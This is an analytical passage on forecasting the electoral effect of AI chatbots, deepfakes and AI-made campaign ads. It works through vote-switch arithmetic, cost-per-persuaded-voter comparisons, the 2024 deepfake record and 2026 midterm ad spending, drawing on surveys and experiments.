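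*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 U.S. adults in mid-October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that this was 15% of chatbot users, and that 40% of the election users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

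More people expected to get political information from chatbots than actually did. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% expected to do so. Registered voters follow politics more than other adults, which accounts for some of the difference between expectation and use.

### When the campaign texts first

Campaigns can be the first to bring up politics with voters. In the 2026 midterms, a growing number used AI to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to change their minds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, did so despite being "personally pretty against AI". A person usually writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*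 (2026).

Few voters have long exchanges with political chatbots. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, which sells a chatbot service that texts voters, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is between 0.5% and 2% of the people contacted. His other figures fit that range, since the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every 100 texts. All these figures come from the vendor, which has an incentive to overstate them.

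Someone who exchanges ten texts with a campaign's bot comes closer to the conditions of a survey experiment than anyone in the covert group did, because the bot argues openly and the person knows the subject is politics. But people who keep replying that long chose to, and many of them probably support the candidate already. For people who never reply, the text is an ordinary campaign message. Ordinary texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*, but that figure doesn't measure whether they change anyone's choice of candidate.

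North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Campaigns don't have to say that the bot is trying to persuade them, so the disclosure probably won't make its arguments much less persuasive.

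## How can these measurements be turned into a forecast of votes?

A chatbot can persuade several times as many of the people it talks to as an ad does and still win fewer votes, because so few people talk to it. To compare the two, a forecaster has to combine the strength of a message with the size of its audience:

votes switched = voters × reach × switch rate × persistence − votes won back

The number of voters comes from turnout in past elections. Reach comes from platforms' view counts, campaigns' records, or surveys that ask people what they have seen. The switch rate is the net share of recipients who change their vote because of the message, which is the persuasion effect in percentage points that randomised experiments measure. Persistence comes from experiments that question the same people again weeks later.

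The evidence is weakest for the last term, the votes that opposing messages win back. Researchers can rarely randomise both sides of a campaign at once, so a forecaster usually has to run the same calculation for the other side and subtract the result.

### A message with a large audience

In an invented election with 5 million voters, a message reaches 40% of them, or 2 million people. It persuades 0.5% of those, or 10,000, to change their vote. Half of them still hold their new view on election day, which leaves 5,000 switched votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them moves by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn instead kept 5,000 of that candidate's supporters at home, the rival would gain no votes, and the gap would move by only 0.1 points.

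The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the case | Votes switched | Movement in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 0.2 points |
| Reach of 1% instead of 40% | 125 | 0.005 |
| Reach of 100% | 12,500 | 0.5 |
| Switch rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Switch rate of 3% | 30,000 | 1.2 |
| Persistence of 10% instead of 50% | 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Persistence of 100% | 10,000 | 0.4 |

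Persistence can raise the forecast the least, since it can at most double it. Reach can raise the forecast by two and a half times, but it can also cut it to almost nothing, since most online content reaches almost no one. The switch rate has the most room to rise. A rate of 3% would be extraordinary in a presidential race but is about average for campaign contact on a ballot measure.

If a message reached every voter and its effect never faded, a switch rate of 0.5% would move the margin by only one point. A forecaster who expects an ordinary message to overturn a two-point lead between well-known candidates is assuming a much higher switch rate than campaign experiments have found. A much smaller effect could change the result of a very close election. George W. Bush's 537-vote lead in Florida in 2000 would have disappeared if 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore.

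Opposing messages shrink these numbers further. If the other side reaches 30% of voters with an equally persuasive message, it wins back 3,750 votes. The net gain is then 1,250 votes, or 0.05 points.

### A chatbot with a small audience

Now suppose the same campaign texts those 2 million people with a chatbot. About 1% of them have a long exchange with it, in line with vendor figures from the 2026 midterms, so it reaches 20,000 people, or 0.4% of the electorate. Suppose it persuades 3% of them, or 600 people. That rate is at the upper end of the average shift of 2 to 3 points in the American presidential experiment, if a shift on a rating scale is treated as a share of votes. If a third of the effect lasts, the campaign gains 200 votes and the margin moves by 0.008 points.

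The chatbot's switch rate is six times the ad's, but it reaches a hundredth as many people. To match the ad's 5,000 votes, the campaign would need to hold long conversations with 500,000 people, a tenth of all voters.

A chatbot that people choose to consult could gain a candidate more votes than the ad. About 3% of American adults told Pew that they wanted suggestions from chatbots about how to choose whom to vote for, which would be 150,000 people in the invented election. Suppose they all asked one biased chatbot about an obscure judicial race on election day, and it led 10% of them to switch to the candidate it favored. The effect would have no time to fade, so the candidate would gain 15,000 votes and the margin would move by 0.6 points, three times as much as with the ad. This is close to a worst case, because people use different chatbots and many would never ask about that race. If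 only a fifth of those people used the biased chatbot, the candidate would gain 3,000 votes.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues that studies of persuasive content have focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

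There is good evidence that messages of the same kind differ little in how persuasive they are. In the Swayable archive, an ad two standard deviations better than average was only about twice as persuasive as the average ad. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 messages from 24 language models on ten American political issues. The largest model was, by some measures, at least thousands of times the size of the smallest, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain in persuasion than the last.

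Research on vaccine headlines best illustrates how much reach varies. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) wanted to know which Facebook posts had put Americans off COVID-19 vaccination in the first three months of 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. They first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the same headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. One quality, how strongly a headline implied that the vaccine harms people's health, reliably predicted how much the headline reduced people's intention to get vaccinated.

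The researchers then used crowd ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that had circulated widely on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than the others, but they had only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, false claims lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points among people who saw them. A rough version of the calculation is easy to do by hand:

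8.7 million views × 1.5 points ÷ 233 million users ≈ 0.06 points per user

The researchers themselves estimated that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate and came from respected news outlets.

A single *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination drew 54.9 million views. That is more than six times the views of all the flagged links combined and about 270 times the average for a link in the data. The article said that nobody yet knew why the doctor had died, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article.

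The team also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it may be too high. The 2.7 billion views amount to nearly twelve per user, and adding up their effects overstates the total if the twelfth headline affects people less than the first. Baum and colleagues found that testing how repeated doses add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. Repetition should inflate the total for sceptical stories more than for flagged ones, because users saw many more sceptical stories. The true ratio may therefore be below 46, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for flagged falsehoods to have had the larger effect.

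The number of deepfakes in circulation is therefore a poor guide to how many votes they move. A few fakes that politicians or newspapers pass on to millions of people could move more votes than thousands that hardly anyone watches, and an accurate but misleading news story could move more than all of them combined.

Tappin's argument works best for comparisons between similar messages in similar contests. Persuasiveness also varies a lot across contests. The average presidential ad gains less than one point, while a chatbot arguing about college tuition for illegal immigrants gained about 20. Effects can differ widely even within one experiment. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the eight strategies raised support for the petition by 0.02 to 0.25 SD. Their effects on signing differed much less, and the researchers concluded that getting people to engage at all may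 be the main obstacle.

A presidential campaign that already reaches most voters also cannot reach ten times as many, so it can gain only by finding better messages or better targets. Extra exposure does nothing for people who were never going to change, as Acronym's campaign, with 754 ads per person, suggests.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns pay to reach people, so another way to compare methods is to divide the cost of reaching one person by the chance of persuading them. Chen and colleagues did this in their 2025 framework, which uses Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans either talked to a chatbot, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.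 Each raised support by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that remained a month later, so Chen and colleagues used 5 points as the lasting effect of both.

To price the video, Chen and colleagues assumed that a campaign would show it as a YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip, at $50 per 1,000 views. They then had to guess how much of its effect would remain outside a survey that required participants to watch and pay attention. The 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked gave estimates from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%. The ad would then persuade 0.05% of viewers at 5 cents a view, or $100 per persuaded voter.

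Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, at about $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering $1 for taking part lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting through Prolific, a paid-survey website, cost $2.39. If 5% of participants were persuaded, the cost per persuaded voter would be $74, $53 or $48, respectively.

On these numbers the chatbot is cheaper, but only because Chen and colleagues discounted the ad's effect by 99% and did not discount the chatbot's. They describe this as an extreme case, and other assumptions reverse the result.

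| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Cost per persuaded voter, ad | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the ad, 100% for the chatbot (as published) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for the ad, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340 to $530 |

Someone who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an ad to end, so a forecast should discount the chatbot's measured effect less than the ad's, but still discount it somewhat. Chen and colleagues counted a conversation even if the user typed only one message, and they found Prolific participants more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. They also noted that the paid invitation had to be shown to 8,253 users to get 73 who typed at least two messages.

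The $7 figure for ads looks too low. Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Facebook and Instagram ads works out to $33 or more per net vote, and television costs far more. The $7 figure is lower partly because this framework counts people as "persuaded voters" if they came to support a tuition policy. Persuading them to vote for another presidential candidate would cost much more by either method. A forecaster should therefore use the framework to compare methods and take the cost per vote from studies that measure votes.

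The number of people a campaign can reach also limits the votes it can gain. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that hired all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters at the assumed rate. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. They expected a month of YouTube ads seen by 42 million people to persuade fewer, about 21,000, but this comparison again depends on the 99% discount. With the median expert's discount, the YouTube ads would persuade about 294,000.

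Better chatbots have not changed the comparison much. In 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer models were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on tuition. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost would fall to between $32 and $49 per persuaded voter. But Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, and a 50% gain is small compared with the uncertainty in a discount that could be anywhere from 1% to 60%.

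Getting people to talk may become easier or harder as they grow used to political chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contact on an issue they cared about. The contact was with either a person or a chatbot and was meant either to inform or to persuade. In both countries people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom of opinion, trusted the organisation behind it less, and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. They were not clearly less willing to take part, which is the outcome closest to reach. The experiment is therefore better evidence that chatbots will damage a campaign's reputation than that people will refuse to talk to them, and nobody in it had to decide whether to answer a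 real text.

### Giving a range instead of a number

None of the inputs is known precisely, so a single figure such as 5,000 votes looks more accurate than it is. A forecaster can give each input a range and combine the ranges. Suppose that reach, the switch rate and persistence in the first case could each plausibly be anywhere from half to double the assumed value. Using the three low values gives 625 votes, and using the three high ones gives 40,000. That range is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

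When the errors are unrelated, the uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Three factors of 2 then combine to 2 raised to the power √3, or about 3.3, rather than 8. The forecast is then about 1,500 to 16,600 votes, which would move the margin by 0.06 to 0.7 points. When the inputs have distributions of different shapes, it is easier to have a computer draw random values from each range thousands of times and report the middle 90% of the results.

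The errors are often related. A scandal that leads the news every night will reach more people and also stay in their minds longer. In such cases the wider range is safer.

The forecaster must still turn a forecast of votes into a forecast of who wins. Suppose that, before the message, the forecaster thinks one candidate is equally likely to finish anywhere from five points behind to five points ahead. A message that shifts the margin by 0.2 points in that candidate's favor changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 0.2 points. The chance of that is 0.2 ÷ 10, or 2%. For the texting chatbot, the chance is about one in 1,250. The chance is higher in a race that polls show to be very close, and practically zero in a safe one.

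### Selection and double counting

Several errors can push a forecast too high or too low, and most are easy to make when the numbers come from different studies.

Probably the most common mistake is to discount a field result for something it already includes. The effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* already allows for people in the covert group who never saw the argument, so a forecaster should multiply it only by the share of voters who use the chatbot. The starting ranges given earlier for campaign messages are gains on polling day, so they already account for persistence, which should be set to 100%. Results from field experiments during a real campaign also include the effect of opposing messages on the same voters. Discounting for any of these a second time makes the forecast too low.

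Counting people more than once makes the forecast too high. A million views may come from 300,000 people, some of them too young to vote or living in another state. If three messages each have a switch rate of 0.5%, the total is usually less than 1.5%, because they reach many of the same people and the most persuadable will have switched after the first. Another message should add less when a campaign has already done more.

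A forecast should account for selection, because the people who receive a message are rarely like those in the experiment. For example, a candidate's bot cannot win over the people who chat with it if they already support that candidate. A forecaster who picks the most persuasive ad from a batch of tests should also expect it to do worse next time, because part of its lead was luck.

A forecast of AI's effect should also subtract the votes the campaign would have won without it. If a campaign moves its budget from ads worth 5,000 votes to a chatbot worth 6,000, AI has added 1,000 votes, and fears about AI should be compared with that figure.

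### What should change the forecast

Election results are nearly useless for checking forecasts of this size, because polls routinely miss the final margin by several points, an error large enough to hide a shift of 0.2 points. Even a randomised experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a point in a close race, or somewhat fewer if the researchers know how those people voted in the past.

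Reach is much easier to observe, often within days. If a forecaster expected a deepfake to reach 40% of the 5 million voters but it got only 30,000 views, as the Connolly clip did on Facebook, the forecast should fall from 5,000 votes to 75 at most. If television news showed the clip that evening without saying it was fake, the forecast should go back up. For chatbots, the most useful figures are the share of people who reply to a campaign's texts and the share who ask for advice on how to vote. A rise from 1% to 10% in either would matter more than any improvement in persuasiveness measured so far.

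The switch rate should change more slowly, and mainly in response to randomised tests that follow people until they vote. If such a test found that a general-election message still gained two or three points on polling day among voters who knew both candidates well, that would contradict the starting ranges and justify raising them. A large effect in a survey taken minutes after a conversation would not justify raising them, because earlier experiments of that kind have found large effects and the forecast already allows for them.

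## Did the forecasts for the 2024 and 2026 elections come true?

In June 2018 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that several researchers had bet drinks on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before anyone debunked it. That did not happen.

Later forecasts are harder to score because most were made without naming an event that would prove them wrong. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that AI was making the problem worse. The ranking came from a survey of about 1,500 experts and covered all kinds of falsehood, not only those made with AI. In a Pew survey before the 2024 presidential election, 57% of American adults were very or extremely concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information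 about the candidates.

A few researchers disagreed at the time. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that anyone who wants misinformation can already find more than they could ever read, so extra supply mostly competes for the same readers. They also argued that better fakes would not matter much, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and rarely see misinformation. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misleading content. AI also makes a tailored message cheaper to write but no cheaper to deliver. Most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they could not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

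### The 2024 record

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the warnings against every case that *Wired* magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They judged that 39 of the 78 were not meant to deceive anyone. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retribution.

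For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. This is a good argument about single fakes, but it is weaker for a propagandist who wants thousands of items, as the operators of DC Weekly did, because the total cost would be large at a few hundred dollars each. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the hard part is getting anyone to look at the fakes.

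"Cheap fakes", which are made without AI, were also far more common than AI fakes in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that they outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

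European counts were low as well. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. According to VICE, the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results. Simon and Altay's 2025 review reached a similar conclusion.

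Foreign propagandists tried AI in 2024 without much success. That August, OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian group had used to write articles for websites posing as left-wing and right-wing American news outlets. Most of the group's social media posts had received few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its products failed, but other people could also see how little attention the posts got. A more successful fake, which Microsoft traced to a Russian group, used an actor to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

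The warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reports that sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections before the 2024 vote, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering some election questions. I doubt the state laws explain much of the low count. Many only required disclaimers, which an anonymous forger can ignore, and the use of AI in campaign ads rose steeply over the next two years even though more states had passed such laws.

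### Slovakia and New Hampshire

People who think deepfakes have already changed an election usually cite Slovakia, where conditions were good for a fake. The fake audio of Michal Šimečka spread in the last two days before the September 2023 vote, when Slovak law requires the media and politicians to stop campaigning, so he had little opportunity to reply. The race was also tight, and voters had several similar parties to choose from.

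However, Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points, 18% to 23%. For the clip to have caused the whole gap, it would have had to move 2.5% of all Slovak voters from his party straight to the winner. If those who left his party had instead stayed at home or chosen other parties, the party would have had to lose about a fifth of its supporters in two days. If only one voter in five heard the clip, the necessary share among those who heard it would be five times as high. Nobody measured how many heard it or what they did next, so it may well have lost him some votes, but it is very unlikely to have decided the election.

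The Biden robocall in New Hampshire had a smaller audience. The state's attorney general estimated that it went to between 5,000 and 25,000 voters two days before the primary. Biden won by roughly 50,000 votes, even though his supporters had to write in his name. Even if every recipient had been a Biden supporter who then stayed home, the call would not have changed the result.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that the call worked only on someone who believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. Because it was a fixed recording, a human impersonator could have made it. AI barely reduced the cost, since the magician who produced the audio said he was paid $150. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million under rules that apply to any robocall. A researcher with the list of numbers called could compare recipients' turnout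 with that of similar Democrats who were not called, but nobody appears to have done so.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI on a large scale in 2026, two years later than forecasters had expected. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. By May 2026 it had identified 33 such ads, which had cost about $20 million to run, and by early September it had identified 164, which had cost just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 220 ads by 11 October. After the election, the total was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

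Total spending on political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). AI-made ads therefore accounted for less than 3% of the money. That share includes some ads of little concern, in which AI only replaced stock footage such as a handshake. But the researchers find AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss any in which nobody noticed the AI.

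Republicans used AI far more than Democrats, accounting for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in October. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters react more favourably to the technology because their leaders support it. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that only 27% of the ads disclosed the use of AI. Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer but no federal rule does, so many of the ads without one were probably legal. In September, ads without disclaimers made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so they cost more on average than ads with disclaimers.

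James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a target for several advertisers at once:

- The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a realistic Talarico read out social media posts that the real one had written years earlier. The words "AI-generated" were in small type in a corner, as Express Tribune (2026) described.
- His opponent, Ken Paxton, posted a video in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender.
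- A group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI-made ads within days. In one, according to PolitiFact, he stood in the street as a dishevelled preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". One of the group's ads drew millions of views.

The committee's ad showed a deepfake of Talarico saying mostly things he had really written, so a fact-checker could object to the pictures but not to most of the words. In Paxton's video, the words were fake too. Covert Russian accounts were circulating their own deepfakes of Talarico at the same time, and the fake newscast about Sherrod Brown in Ohio probably also came from Russia.

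The Citizens for Sanity ad drew enough views to pass the threshold in the 2018 bet. It would probably still not have won the bet, because many viewers must have recognised the preacher as a caricature.

### What an election result can show

Talarico's victory does not prove NPR's claim that the AI ads had not swayed voters. A candidate who would have won by four points without the ads could lose two points to them and still win by two, and two points would be a very large effect for an ad. The ads could also have helped him, by angering his supporters or bringing him donations. They also ran alongside all the other ads in the Texas race. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that advertisers spent over $112 million there between 8 and 27 September alone, and no one can pick out the effect of a few AI-made clips from the final count.

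Results elsewhere were mixed. In Indonesia, the Golkar party used a synthetic video of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, to endorse its candidates. NPR (2024) reported that Suharto's former son-in-law, whom Golkar also backed, soon became president. In the Netherlands in October 2025, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's Freedom Party ran a Facebook page with AI-made images attacking the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans. Wilders apologised, and both his party and Timmermans's then lost seats. In an Ohio school board race, three Republican-endorsed men who made AI clips of their female opponents all lost, according to the New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Catherine Connolly won easily in Ireland.

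Campaigns that are losing have more reason to try something risky, so AI ads could be linked to defeat even if they did no harm to the campaigns that used them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that the ads backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI, and mentions Andrew Cuomo, who lost the New York mayoral race after his AI ads about Zohran Mamdani drew wide criticism. But Cuomo was already behind in the polls when he ran them.

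In a poll that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But voters have long told pollsters that they dislike attack ads, and campaigns keep paying for them. In the Los Angeles mayoral race, supporters of Spencer Pratt made many AI videos, and his rival Nithya Raman ended an ad with the line "No AI was used in the making of this video." Washington Monthly (2026) rightly warned that one mayoral campaign is too little data to judge whether AI ads work.

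A randomised test comparing an AI-made attack ad with an ordinary ad that makes the same accusation could settle much of this. Campaigns may have run such tests privately, since companies like Swayable sell them, but no randomised test of the 2026 ads appears to be public. The closest substitute is the Warren experiment, which found no clear difference between a deepfake and an attack ad.

If AI-made ads work about as well as ordinary ones, $187 million spent on them would win roughly 935,000 votes, at the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues used for television. That is under 1% of the more than 100 million votes cast in a typical midterm, and the votes would be spread over more than 30 states. Nearly all of them would have gone the same way without AI, because the advertisers would have spent the money on ordinary ads. AI's contribution is the difference in votes won between the two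 kinds of ad, which could be zero or negative, plus the effect of whatever the campaigns did with the money they saved on production.

### What the counts miss

Trackers can list only the fakes that someone has noticed. A trader in Jaipur told NPR that friends had sent him AI-made memes on WhatsApp during India's 2024 election, and private messages like these reach a public list only if a recipient reports them. AI-written text is even harder to spot, unless its makers are careless, as DC Weekly's operators were.

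Fake video is becoming difficult to identify too. When the Texas Tribune (2026) examined an ad from the Texas primaries that showed the Republican Wesley Hunt in a polling place, it could not fully rely on detection software and also pointed to blurred signs, an oddly folded flag and unnatural movements. Better generators will remove clues like these, so a tracker's list could stop growing while the number of fakes keeps rising.

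Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the 78 cases could mean either that election deepfakes were rare or that the list has many gaps. The German Marshall Fund, which started counting a few months earlier, listed 133. Two lists can give an estimate of what both have missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish:

total ≈ (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

If 50 of the cases on *Wired*'s list were also on the Fund's, the estimate would be 78 × 133 ÷ 50, or about 207 cases. If 20 were on both, it would be about 519. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both depend on what journalists report, so the true total would be higher than the estimate. Both lists also provide little information about private messages.

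The gaps matter less for a single fake with an enormous audience. Journalists have many chances to hear about a clip that millions of people see, so the counts are fairly good evidence that no undetected deepfake reached most of a country in 2024. They are poor evidence about whether there were many small fakes, but small fakes need a large combined audience to matter. If trackers missed a thousand fakes with 5,000 viewers each, those fakes reached 5 million people. If 0.5% of those people switched their vote and half of that effect lasted until polling day, the fakes would have moved 12,500 votes, spread over every election in the world that year.

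### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: synthetic media would flood elections | 78 to 133 known cases worldwide for 2024; $187 million of AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms | Wrong about 2024, partly right about 2026 |
| Persuasion: fakes would swing election results | No result that anyone has traced to a fake, and no public randomised test of the 2026 ads | No support for large effects; small ones remain unmeasured |
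| Disruption: a fake would throw an election into chaos | Short-lived alarms in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland | Wrong so far |

The clearest disruption of an election in 2024 was in Romania. In December, the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu. The campaign relied mainly on networks of accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes. It supports the World Economic Forum's worry about disinformation in general, but is little evidence for the forecast about deepfakes.

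The sceptics' forecasts were more accurate than those they criticised, but their argument did not fully account for the 2026 ads. Simon, Altay and Mercier reasoned that cheaper fakes would not reach a larger audience, because attention is limited and delivery still costs money. That was true of anonymous propagandists in 2024, but an American campaign with a large budget can buy the audience, and in 2026 many did. The three researchers also set aside as speculation the possibility that chatbots would build relationships with people and then mislead them. Velez and colleagues have since tested something close to that for eight weeks and found a very small effect.

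Past false alarms are weak evidence about the next election. Kapoor and Narayanan list similar warnings in 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model, before the 2020 election, and in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model. The predicted wave of misinformation did not arrive in any of these cases. But once the tools were good and cheap enough, advertisers' use of them grew from almost nothing to $187 million within two years. A forecaster extrapolating from the earlier alarms would have missed that growth.

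By September 2026 some experts were predicting a different harm. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worried less about AI duping people than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, expected people to tire of constant vigilance and start assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Researchers can't check either prediction by counting ads or votes.

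## When would weak average persuasion be a bad guide?

Weak average persuasion was a good guide to the 2024 elections. But an average that describes most voters accurately can still miss harm that comes from a few unusual people or changes the conditions in which everyone votes.

### People who see far more than the average

Propaganda reaches people very unevenly. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly found this pattern in the research on false and extremist content they reviewed for *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposures to extremist channels.

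Suppose a propagandist's posts get 10 million views from a million people, in the same proportions as the Russian posts. The 10,000 heaviest users see 700 posts each, and everyone else sees about three. A survey experiment that shows one post to a cross-section of the public approximates what most of these people experience, but it provides very little evidence about the heaviest users.

The best reply is that the heaviest users sought out this content and already agreed with it, so it had no one to persuade. Budak and colleagues report that 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. When Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites and consumed as much fringe content as before.

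Weak average persuasion can be a bad guide when a fake prompts people to act on views they already hold. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures seem to have come from people who already supported the cause. If a fake similarly prompted people who were already considering violence to act, a survey of average opinion would not detect it. Budak and colleagues, who are sceptical about mass persuasion, think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among heavy consumers of such material, and they cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. To measure this effect, researchers would need platforms' records of who saw what, matched with evidence of what those people did next, but platforms rarely share even total exposure figures.

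An average is also a poor guide to how synthetic media influences people whose decisions affect everyone else. In Romania in December 2024, the judges' conclusions about a TikTok campaign mattered regardless of its effect on voters. Journalists and politicians have a similar power over rumours because they often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than the original posts reach.

### How much misinformation people see

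Critics of this sceptical view also dispute that exposure is low. Most of the studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed counted visits to websites that researchers or fact-checkers had listed as untrustworthy. By that measure, misinformation made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and fake news sites made up 0.1% of their media diet, including television. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, argue that the share is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that misinformation changes important beliefs and behaviour.

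An inclusive definition of misinformation covers true facts presented misleadingly. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the reply, said in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that the problem "widens significantly" once such content counts. *Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024) also traces much of the disagreement to definitions. A narrow count can miss the indirect spread of a false story as well. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) points out that the story's gist can reach people who never saw the original, through news organisations that would never cite the source.

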